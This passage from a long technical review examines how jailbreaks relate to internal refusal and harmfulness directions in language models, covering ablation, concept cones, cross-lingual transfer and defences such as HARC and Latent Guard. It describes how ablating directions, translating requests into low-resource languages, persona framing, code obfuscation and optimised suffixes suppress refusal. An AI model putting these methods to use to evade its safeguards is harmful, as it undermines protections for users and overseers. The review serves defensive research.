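The problem also affects comparisons between sets of directions. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) studies jailbreaks that translate or respell a request in one of 18 languages. For each language, Ifebi and colleagues built a harmfulness subspace, a small set of directions that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They compared it with the English subspace using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to flat spaces of more dimensions. The angles approached 90 degrees for the languages with the least training data,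 and Ifebi and colleagues infer that harmful content takes a misaligned route through the model.

However, probes for harm in Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance in the late layers. A probe that has learned nothing has more or less random weights, and in a space this large a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given direction. At least for those languages and layers, the angle could therefore mean that the harm signal is missing, not that it points elsewhere. Ifebi and colleagues also model refusal as requiring a projection above 0.95, so that threshold determines whether a weak signal counts as a failure to trigger refusal.

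### What happens when the directions are added or removed

Directions that differ in angle may still have the same effect. Joad and colleagues added each of the eleven directions to the activations and tested the models on 200 prompts, half of which the models should have declined. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should have declined and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. They describe the directions as one shared control knob for refusal.

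At that strength, however, the model refuses nearly everything, so any strong push towards refusal would look much the same. Lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, over-refusal in Gemma ranged from 38% to 82% across directions. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person and the over-refusal direction both made the model refuse 95% of the prompts it should refuse, but the first also made it refuse 38% of harmless prompts and the second 65%. The trade-offs are therefore similar but not identical. Oddly, over-refusal at the weakest setting was 20% to 29%, well below the 50% that Joad and colleagues report for the unsteered model.

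The directions changed how the model refused more clearly than whether it refused. In Gemma, steering with the direction for treating the model as a person produced refusals that were all about the model's nature or abilities, while the safety directions mostly produced refusals about harm. In Llama, the first of these directions led most often to refusals about safety, so direction and refusal style don't always match. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. Each kind has its own direction, and either direction generally raises refusals, but the reasons given tend to differ.

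Removing a direction separates the types more sharply. After Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction, refusals of hate speech and crime requests almost disappeared in all three models. For the four types with an impossible or unclear task, they put the remaining refusal rate at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but their detailed results range from 0.11 to 0.49, with eight of the twelve values above 0.3. Something other than the safety direction must support those refusals. Llama also still refused 43% of one set of safety requests, so ablation does not perfectly separate safety requests from the rest. Joad and colleagues used prompts that Gemma had refused, which makes the Llama and Qwen figures harder to interpret.

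Ablating directions derived from the same benchmark can have very different effects, even when the directions would be expected to match. Joad and colleagues took two sets of 32 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, one of the four benchmarks. In Gemma, ablating the direction from one set eliminated 1.8% of refusals, while ablating the direction from the other eliminated 75.8%. Directions from random samples of this benchmark had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The set that produced the more effective direction was curated and may have been less typical, but a cosine test that treats samples from one source as interchangeable could easily miss a difference this large.

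They also report that a direction from a mixture of all eleven types ended 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, and take this as evidence of a shared core. In their detailed results, however, those figures come from other ways of choosing the prompts. The even mixture averaged 35% in Qwen, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. The Gemma figure is still much higher than most single types achieved in that model, but these averages are weaker evidence of a shared core than 70% to 87% would be.

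### Smaller parts

If directions are made of smaller parts, some of the parts could be the same even when the directions differ. Joad and colleagues looked for them with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a dictionary direction and each z is its strength. For any activation, nearly all the strengths are zero. A direction is easier to interpret than a whole activation because it is active on only some inputs. The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 directions per layer.

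For each type of refusal, they ranked the entries by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 entries were in all eleven lists. Other entries were specific to one or a few types, such as requests to transcribe audio or predict the future. Distinct refusal directions would then be different mixtures of mostly shared entries, much like r₁ and r₂ above, and steering with any of them would add the shared part.

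This explanation is attractive, but the overlap may be inflated. Few entries are active at any one token, so perhaps far fewer than 1,000 separate refused requests from answered ones. The rest of each list would be entries tied at zero, and a sorting program that breaks ties by position would pick the same ones for every list. The ten-entry lists that Joad and colleagues used for steering are more convincing, because adding those entries increased refusals much more than adding random entries did.

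A shared entry may not have a single meaning, either. A language model that labelled the entries from examples described one as requests for communications that harm the public when given the combined data, but as requests for an unsupported format when given only requests outside the model's abilities. Two jailbreaks that suppress this entry would pass a test of sameness even though there is no agreed description of what they suppress.

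### Many directions that each control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several directions that control the same kind of refusal, rather than comparing different kinds. They used an optimisation method to search for directions that meet two criteria: adding more of the direction makes refusal more likely, and ablating it stops the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

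They found whole regions of such directions, which they describe as concept cones. A cone in this sense starts from N basis directions, b₁ to b_N, all at right angles, and contains every mixture of them with no negative amounts:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Every direction in the cone should control refusal. In two dimensions, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in smaller models, so where a cone ends is also a matter of degree.

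Two basis directions of a cone have a cosine of zero, yet each can switch refusal off, so a low cosine is poor evidence that two jailbreaks do different things. This also shows how a single direction can be enough to control refusal, as Arditi and colleagues found, without capturing its full structure. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicit by defining steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions beyond which adding more brings little extra control over a behaviour. In Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, safety refusal needed only one direction, but several different directions worked about equally well.

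When the model was told to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control. Wang and colleagues conclude that this general kind of refusal has a richer structure. However, they built the directions for general refusal from written answers and the safety directions from prompts alone, so part of the difference may come from the method.

### Right angles are not independence

Two directions at right angles do not necessarily belong to separate mechanisms. Within one layer they are partly separate, because removing one leaves the projection on the other unchanged. But later layers take the whole activation as input and can turn a change along one direction into a change along another.

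Suppose an activation has three numbers. A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0) are both refusal directions, and the third number stands for everything else. Suppose also that the next layer copies the amount along A and adds it to the amount along B.

| | Earlier layer | Cosine with B | Later layer | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal processing | (3, 1, 12) | 0.08 | (3, 4, 12) | 0.31 |
| A ablated | (0, 1, 12) | 0.08 | (0, 1, 12) | 0.08 |

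Ablating A barely changes B in the earlier layer. In the later layer, it lowers the cosine with B from 0.31 to 0.08, because there is nothing left to copy. A jailbreak that suppresses A early on and one that blocks the copying would look different in the earlier layer but the same on B in the later one.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of influence in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the standard difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either weakened the other in later layers.

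They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ pass it if, at every layer l under consideration,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l with μ ablated, λ)  and  cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l with λ ablated, μ)

The ablation applies at every layer, so the test covers indirect effects that build up through the network. In the example, A and B fail the test because of the drop from 0.31 to 0.08. Exact equality is unrealistic in a real model, so Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to keep the differences small over the first 90% of layers.

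They found several directions that were nearly independent of one another and of the standard direction. These directions controlled refusal better than random ones, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together removed more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the standard direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain, which is good evidence that the independent directions are not just copies of one signal.

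However, the directions may have more in common than their independence suggests. Wollschläger and colleagues trained them all towards the same target answers, which they had generated by intervening on the standard direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

In their last experiment, they optimised jailbreak suffixes both to obtain an answer and to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes succeeded on 36% of requests, about as often as ablating that direction did. Text in a prompt can therefore suppress a refusal direction other than the standard one. Ordinary jailbreaks may seldom do this, since they aren't optimised for it as these suffixes were, but a classification that measures only the standard direction could miss the ones that do.

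### Danger or grammar

A direction could also pass every test of sameness and still represent something other than what its name suggests. One forum post argues that the refusal direction mainly tracks register, meaning whether a text reads as an instruction or a description, rather than how dangerous the text is. Its author wrote 20 sets of four sentences, each with a request and a statement about something harmful and a request and a statement about something harmless, and measured their projections onto the refusal direction in nine small models. Register accounted for far more of the variation than content did, and the harmless sentence often had the higher projection.

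This is a small, informal study without peer review, and its direction differs from the one the other studies use. The study derives its direction from stock phrases of refusal and agreement, averaging activations over all tokens, while Arditi and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests at the template tokens. The post doesn't report steering with the direction to see whether it controls refusal. A statement that bombs are explosive gives a model nothing to refuse, so a large difference between statements and requests is not surprising.

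Better-matched comparisons suggest that register is only part of the explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same grammatical form and still found a difference they could track. Ifebi and colleagues replaced only the harmful phrases in 385 requests and had people check that length and sentence structure stayed the same. Linear probes separated the two versions well in every language except those with the least training data. The probes can't have relied on register, though they might have learned vocabulary. The post is still a useful warning for jailbreak research, because role play and code both change a request's register along with its apparent harm.

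### When no fixed direction is enough

Cones and shared ingredients still assume that flat directions describe refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) modifies this slightly by measuring the direction from a reference point other than zero. The reference point matters for ablation, which in the worked example near the start moved a harmful request's projection to 0 even though the harmless average was 1.4. Moving the reference point also changes the cosine between an activation and a direction, but not the cosine between two shifts, because the reference point cancels out.

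*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that departs further from a single line by modelling refusal as a manifold, a surface that may curve. If the surface curves, the direction out of refusal depends on where the request's activations start. Two jailbreaks could then cross the same boundary by shifting activations in different directions, or make the same shift and have different results. The stronger effects that Kirch and colleagues obtained from a non-linear probe are consistent with some curvature but don't establish it.

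Joad and colleagues also cite research on "hydra" features, parts of the refusal mechanism that stay inactive until something suppresses earlier parts. Measurements on plain requests would miss them. A jailbreak might have to suppress these backups as well as the main signal, so the same initial drop in that signal could lead to an answer in one case and a refusal in another.

In models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusal depends partly on the reasoning text as well as on the activations that researchers usually steer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared steering with the original reasoning text in place, with no reasoning text, and with reasoning that the model rewrote under steering. The original text partly counteracted the steering, and reasoning written under steering still influenced the answer after the steering had stopped. For these models, comparing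 two jailbreaks at the end of the prompt misses the effect of the reasoning text, because the model has not written it yet.

### Fixing the test in advance

None of this rules out grouping jailbreaks by internal mechanism. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure using a cut-off on a continuous scale, and different medical organizations have set it at different levels. The diagnosis is still useful because it predicts illness and guides treatment. A class of jailbreaks could be useful in the same way, as long as researchers choose the cut-off before seeing which grouping it produces.

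Researchers would need to specify the model, the layer and token position, the method for finding directions, the baseline score for an unrelated change, the threshold, and whether one match is enough to put an attack in a class. They would also need to name a result that the classes should predict, such as which attacks a given remedy will stop, and test that prediction on attacks not used to make these choices. Reporting how many attacks change class when the threshold moves slightly would show how much the classes depend on it.

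Joad and colleagues' two clusters give some idea of what success would look like. The clusters came only from the angles between directions in Gemma, but they separated the refusals that mostly disappeared when the researchers ablated the safety direction in that model from those that often survived. After ablation, no type in the safety cluster had a refusal rate above 0.15, and no type in the other cluster had one below 0.34. The boundary was partly a matter of choice, however, because the researchers chose the number of clusters after seeing the data.

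## Whether the groups hold from one model to another

Joad and colleagues found their two clusters in Gemma, and another model might divide the same refusals differently. Groups of jailbreaks might also vary from model to model. If a group held across models, a developer could classify an attack once and expect the classification to apply to the next model.

Saying that the groups hold across models could mean that many models have a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, that a given attack family suppresses the same one of these in each model, or that a given prompt succeeds on each model. One of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose two models refuse when their refusal signal is above 5, and a jailbreak lowers the signal by 7 in both. If the plain request produces a signal of 9 in one model and 14 in the other, the jailbreak leaves signals of 2 and 7, so it works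 only on the first model even though it has the same effect inside both.

### Finding the directions in other models

Researchers can't use cosines to compare directions from two models, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. Two models have "the same" refusal direction only in the sense that the same method finds a direction in each model and both directions have the same function. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that two networks can turn the same inputs into the same outputs through different internal representations. In the paper's experiments, attacks on a language model's representations jailbroke that model but failed to transfer to others.

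Chua and colleagues looked for the harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma. They calculated one pair of directions from the prompt and another from the response. In all five families, each prompt direction was positively aligned with its counterpart in the response. The separation between harmfulness and refusal in the prompt was less consistent, clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen. Grouping jailbreaks by which of the two signals they suppress depends on that separation, so it may work less well in some families.

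They made this comparison at one layer per model, which they selected with a score:

score = (1 − |cos(h, r)|) × (1 − |cos(h′, r′)|) × |cos(h, h′)| × |cos(r, r′)|

Here h and r are the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and h′ and r′ are those in the response. The score is highest where the expected structure is clearest, so choosing the layer by this score partly explains why the structure appears there. Chua and colleagues also report that harmfulness and refusal separate consistently in the responses, but at layer 27 of Qwen2.5 7B the two directions had a cosine of 0.69, compared with 0.27 in Llama-3.1 8B. They describe Qwen's responses as closer to a single axis.

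Arditi and colleagues' ablation tests on 13 models are stronger evidence than cosine similarities that refusal directions are common, because the similarities don't show that a direction controls anything.

The harmfulness direction may be less consistent across models. Zhao and colleagues tested their harmfulness-based detector on ToxicChat, a dataset of user prompts. It caught 72.7% of unsafe prompts with Llama 2, but only 31.7% with Llama 3 and 34.0% with Qwen2. They suggest that Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly, which would help the detector generalise. However, the Llama 2 version also labelled about 65% of safe prompts as harmful, compared with less than 20% for the other two, so much of its apparent advantage comes from labelling more prompts harmful overall.

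### One model in several languages

Comparing languages within one model allows a more direct test, because a direction from English and one from Thai share the same coordinates. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) ablated directions from one language while models processed harmful requests in others. Without ablation, the models reliably refused harmful requests in German, Chinese and Thai. Ablating a direction from any of these three languages raised compliance to around 90% or more across the languages tested.

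Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Without any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance can't rise much further in the last two languages, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining refusals that ablation removed:

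Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the compliance rate as a fraction. A value of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, and a negative value means that refusals increased.

The English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99% (Δ of about 0.99). The Bashkir direction had a Δ of −1.30 on Bashkir itself. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 72% in Belarusian (Δ of about 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33% in English (Δ of about 0.30), so it seems to include part of what controls refusal in other languages.

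Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore still refuse many requests in Bashkir and Tajik when this direction is added, which suggests that requests translated into these languages mostly fail to trigger refusal rather than disable it. Ivanova tested only one model and checked the translations using Russian and a background in Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages.

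Ifebi and colleagues compared 18 languages in Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They fitted a cone of five refusal directions to recorded English activations and measured how far harmful and harmless requests differed along each direction. Only the first direction separated the two well in other languages. On average, it kept 62% of its English separation in Aya, 55% in Qwen and 27% in Llama, but almost none in the languages with the least training data. They fitted the cone without steering the models, so these figures don't measure how well the directions control refusal.

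One of Ifebi and colleagues' results differs between models. Across languages, the correlation between the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal after the template was −0.79 in Aya and −0.68 in Llama, but +0.53 in Qwen. If recognising harm drove refusal in the same way everywhere, all three correlations should probably be positive. Each is based on at most 18 languages, but a reversal this large is hard to reconcile with their view that all the major patterns are consistent across models.

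### The same attack in different models

An attack that succeeds about equally often in several models may still work differently inside each one. Ifebi and colleagues found that rewriting Korean requests in Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time on Llama and 98% on Aya. But they counted any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if the model had misunderstood the request. They also propose separate mechanisms for changing the script and for mixing languages, but their evidence for these is mostly success rates, because their main activation measurements covered only ordinary translation.

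Direct measurements of the signals are less consistent. Code obfuscation looked like a harmless request in both models that Chua and colleagues mapped. Persona framing suppressed the refusal signal in Llama, but in Qwen the harm and refusal signals were both moderate to high. Persona framing would therefore fall in the "harm recognised, refusal lost" class for Llama and closer to "both survive" for Qwen. Their layer-by-layer results complicate this, because refusal activity was weaker in Qwen for every type of attack.

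Results for remedies and detectors also varied by model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found the loss of harmfulness in every model it tested except MPT 7B. Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred best on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

Some of these differences may come from the prompts rather than the models. PAIR tailors its prompts to the target model, so "PAIR on Llama" and "PAIR on Qwen" are different sets of prompts. Analysing only successful jailbreaks also makes the sets differ, because a model that resists most persona prompts contributes only the unusual ones that worked. A fairer comparison would run identical prompts on every model and include the failures.

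### When the same prompt works on two models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The researchers applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran all 10,329 resulting prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

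Each model answered every prompt ten times, and an automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they were. A prompt's strength on the first model was its average score. A prompt counted as a success on the second model if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models are, they recorded activations for 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model. Then they calculated

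similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

For example, if a prompt's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in another, the models share two of the four neighbours, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Rotating or rescaling a model's coordinates doesn't change the result, so this measure avoids the problem with cosines.

A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another well whenever the two models were highly similar. It also did so for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity isn't the only reason that jailbreaks transfer. The relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six models were that large, and three of them were versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion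 parameters. The six models form only 15 pairs, many of which involve closely related models.

The researchers then tested whether making two models more similar would increase transfer. In three pairs from different families, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other, the teacher, on harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests, and never showed it the teacher's responses to those requests. When Qwen2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher.

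This is better evidence than the original correlation, but the training changed more than similarity. The transfer measure includes only prompts that are strong on the student. If the extra refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, weaker attacks would drop out and the average success on the teacher would rise. Similarity also levelled off early in training, and the changes in transfer did not follow it closely. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training the same student on answers from an unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

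Even if shared representations cause transfer, transferable jailbreaks don't necessarily all belong to one class. Two similar models could share several separate weaknesses, and attacks on any of those weaknesses would transfer. The similarity score comes from harmless prompts, so it can't be used to identify which weakness an attack exploited.

Transfer also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three properties that correlate strongly with whether a suffix works on new prompts and models, one of which is measured on the prompt without the suffix. This fits the earlier example, where the same drop in the refusal signal was enough for one model but not the other.

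### Training can move an attack

The groups can also change within one model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed.

The refusal direction also survived fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues recalculated it by comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now answered. Adding this direction still made the model refuse harmless requests, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. They infer that this kind of fine-tuning mainly changes how a model responds, not what it recognises as harmful. A detector based on the harmfulness signal could therefore keep working. An earlier classification of jailbreaks might no longer apply, because the model now answers many harmful requests without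 a jailbreak.

Defensive training can move attacks from one class to another. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests would activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions. Persona framing and PAIR then moved close to plain harmful requests, while code obfuscation stayed close to harmless ones. The table gives the success rates of PAIR and CodeAttack after this training and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

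| Model and attack | Before training (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Training on both directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, PAIR | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CodeAttack | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CodeAttack | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |

Chua and colleagues explain the difference by saying that their method can only amplify an existing signal, and that CodeAttack leaves almost none. But ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't target the two directions, also worked well against PAIR and failed against CodeAttack. The difference between the attacks therefore holds across two models and two kinds of training, but it may have less to do with the two directions than they suggest. Code may just be further from the requests in the training data.

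The new arrangement isn't permanent either, since further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke the defence. Any report of a jailbreak's class therefore needs to include the model's version as well as the model's name.

### Reasoning models and closed models

Jailbreaks of reasoning models could need different groups, because these models' refusals also depend on the reasoning text. Zhao and colleagues, Chua and colleagues, and Ball and colleagues all studied models that answer directly, and they measured mostly at or near the end of the prompt. In a reasoning model, a jailbreak could leave both signals in place at that point and still succeed because the reasoning leads the model to answer. The reasoning could also restore a refusal that the prompt had suppressed.

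Researchers could test for these effects by measuring both signals throughout the reasoning, as Chua and colleagues did for the first 32 tokens of ordinary answers. They would also need to replace the reasoning while keeping the prompt fixed, to find out whether the reasoning causes the change in the outcome.

Most of the published evidence comes from open models with roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters, many of them released in 2023 or 2024. Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and warn that their results may not apply to larger ones. Chua and colleagues found that their training method also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but they did not test closed models because the method needs access to the weights.

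Outsiders can't read the activations of closed frontier models, so they can't check whether those models have the same directions or whether an attack suppresses them. They can test only whether a prompt that works on an open model also works on a closed one. If it does, both models are vulnerable to that prompt, but possibly for different reasons. Only the developer, or someone given access by the developer, can find out whether the two failures belong in the same group.

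## What a shared mechanism would license

Evidence that two jailbreaks suppress the same signal in the same version of a model only partly supports the conclusions people might draw from it, and each conclusion needs further evidence of its own. A developer might expect a fix for one jailbreak to protect against the other, or one detector to catch both. The developer might also treat a new technique with the same internal effect as another instance of a known failure. A customer or regulator might go further and regard a model as safe once it withstands every known class of jailbreak.

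### Whether a fix carries over

To find out whether a fix carries over, researchers could develop it on one attack and test it on others, some in the same class and some outside it. If the class helps predict where the fix works, the fix should work better inside the class than outside it. It should also leave the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged. Steering experiments have shown that one jailbreak's vector can stop many others, but they don't show whether the vector simply makes the model refuse more often.

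HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is the name of the defensive training from the previous section, which Chua and colleagues designed from their map of the two signals. They reasoned that if harmful requests reliably activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions, an attacker would have to suppress both to get an answer. For each harmful request in the training data, they measured

p = cos(activation at the end-of-instruction position, harmfulness direction)

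q = cos(activation at the post-instruction position, refusal direction)

and trained the model to reduce the penalty

max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

A request with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so training raises its refusal signal. For harmless requests the penalty is max(0, p) + max(0, q), which keeps both signals low. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. The method also trains the model on refusal text and discourages changes to its answers to harmless requests.

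Chua and colleagues tested PAIR, persuasion, nested fiction (DeepInception) and CodeAttack with 100 harmful requests each. They report that average attack success fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1 8B, about 4.7-fold, and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5 7B, about 4.8-fold.

These numbers are rescaled average grades, not shares of requests. GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the reported figure is (average grade − 1) / 4. This formula comes from the evaluation protocol, whereas the main text describes a yes-or-no judgement of each answer. A value of 0.5 could mean that half of the attacks obtained full compliance and the rest were refused, or that every answer was graded 3. The PAIR and CodeAttack percentages in the previous section are on the same scale.

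The reduction also varied widely between attacks. In Llama, the score for persuasion fell from 0.655 to 0.010, while the score for CodeAttack fell by only about a sixth. A developer who expected the average 4.7-fold reduction to apply to jailbreaks in general would greatly overestimate HARC's effect on requests disguised as code.

The next table compares HARC with other defences. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model refuses.

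| Defence | Llama attack score | Llama over-refusal (%) | Qwen attack score | Qwen over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9 | 0.632 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 0.157 | 23.9 | 0.257 | 33.9 |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 0.067 | 48.8 | 0.324 | 16.5 |
| Circuit Breakers (rerouting harmful activations) | 0.120 | 11.3 | 0.509 | 5.7 |
| RepBend (bending activations along safety directions) | 0.078 | 87.8 | 0.019 | 100.0 |
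| CAST (conditional steering) | 0.355 | 28.3 | 0.589 | 12.6 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5 | 0.133 | 2.6 |
| HARC followed by DPO | 0.015 | 10.0 | 0.260 | 5.7 |

The results support the claim that HARC has the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Its average score on five tests of general ability stayed within 0.003 of the original model's. But DPO and RepBend had lower attack scores than HARC in Llama, and RepBend scored far lower in Qwen by refusing every harmless request in the test. The results therefore don't support the broader claim, which Chua and colleagues make in one place, that HARC achieves the strongest robustness.

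It is harder to say how much of this comes from the two directions. Chua and colleagues trained the models without the penalties on the directions, keeping the refusal text and the term that preserves harmless answers. On three of the attacks, this simpler training produced about 70% of HARC's reduction in Llama and 50% in Qwen. It also caused much less over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the penalties improved both results somewhat, more clearly in Qwen, but much of the protection doesn't depend on knowing which signal an attack suppresses.

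The experiment also can't show whether a fix for one jailbreak works on other jailbreaks in the same class. Chua and colleagues mapped persona framing, PAIR and CodeAttack, and in Llama each fell into a different class, so no class has two attacks to compare. Only PAIR and CodeAttack have both a mapping and a reported attack score. Chua and colleagues tested the defence on persuasion and nested fiction but didn't map them, and they mapped persona framing but didn't report its score.

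One testable prediction from the map held in Llama but failed in Qwen. If CodeAttack suppresses both signals in the prompt and the harm signal returns in the answer, a penalty on the answer should help more than a penalty on the prompt. In Llama, the CodeAttack score was 0.220 with the answer penalty and 0.270 with the prompt penalty, where lower is better. In Qwen, the scores were 0.330 and 0.270. Using both penalties gave a worse score than either alone in both models. These are all single training runs, and the differences are small.

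Chua and colleagues' explanation that CodeAttack leaves too little signal to amplify depends on the gradient, which tells training how to change the model. They say it almost vanishes when an activation lies nearly at right angles to both directions. But for a cosine p, its length with respect to the activation x is

√(1 − p²) / ‖x‖

This is largest when p = 0, so the penalty pushes hardest on the activations that they say it can't reach. That strengthens the other explanation, that code was too different from the requests in the training data, which included none of the CodeAttack test prompts.

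The contrast between attacks was less sharp in larger models. HARC lowered CodeAttack's score from 0.688 to 0.242 in Llama-3.1 70B and from 0.632 to 0.438 in Qwen2.5 72B. But over-refusal on CoCoNot, a second benchmark, rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen.

### One detector for a class

A detector for a class of jailbreaks should flag new members of the class but not harmless prompts in the same format. Zhao and colleagues tested part of this with Latent Guard, their detector based on the harmfulness score. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set its two centres, and it uses activations the model already computes. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe.

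Each cell below gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3. The jailbreaks in each column had succeeded on that column's model.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Templates, including personas | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
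| Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, which is impressive for a detector that needs so little data. But it missed most of the successful persuasion prompts in Llama 2 and nearly half of the templates in Qwen2. Much of its advantage on persuasion comes from the weakness of Llama Guard 3, which caught none of the prompts in Llama 2.

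Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4% of the templates in Qwen2. The harm was therefore detectable from the text, at least by another model, and Latent Guard missed it because of how Qwen2 represents those prompts or how the score summarises the representation. A safeguard that raised an alarm whenever either detector did would catch at least 91.4% of these templates and at least 75% of the persuasion prompts, but it would also raise the false alarms of both. Llama Guard 3 alone flagged half of the harmless requests in the last row for Qwen2.

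The detector catches every jailbreak in the "harm recognised" class by definition, because a positive harmfulness score both triggers the alarm and puts a jailbreak in that class. These results are therefore weaker evidence about classes than they may seem. It would be more informative to know what share of a new type of jailbreak will fall in the class. For the known types in the table, that share ranges from 41.6% to 100%.

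The table also has no harmless requests in the same format as the jailbreaks. Its harmless requests are plain ones that sound dangerous, with no persona or persuasion around them. Latent Guard classified all of them correctly in Llama 2, but the same version flagged most of the safe prompts in ToxicChat, so a detector's false-alarm rate can change a great deal from one set of harmless prompts to another.

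### Probes in deployed safeguards

Two AI laboratories published accounts in January 2026 of probes built for real products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers studied probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

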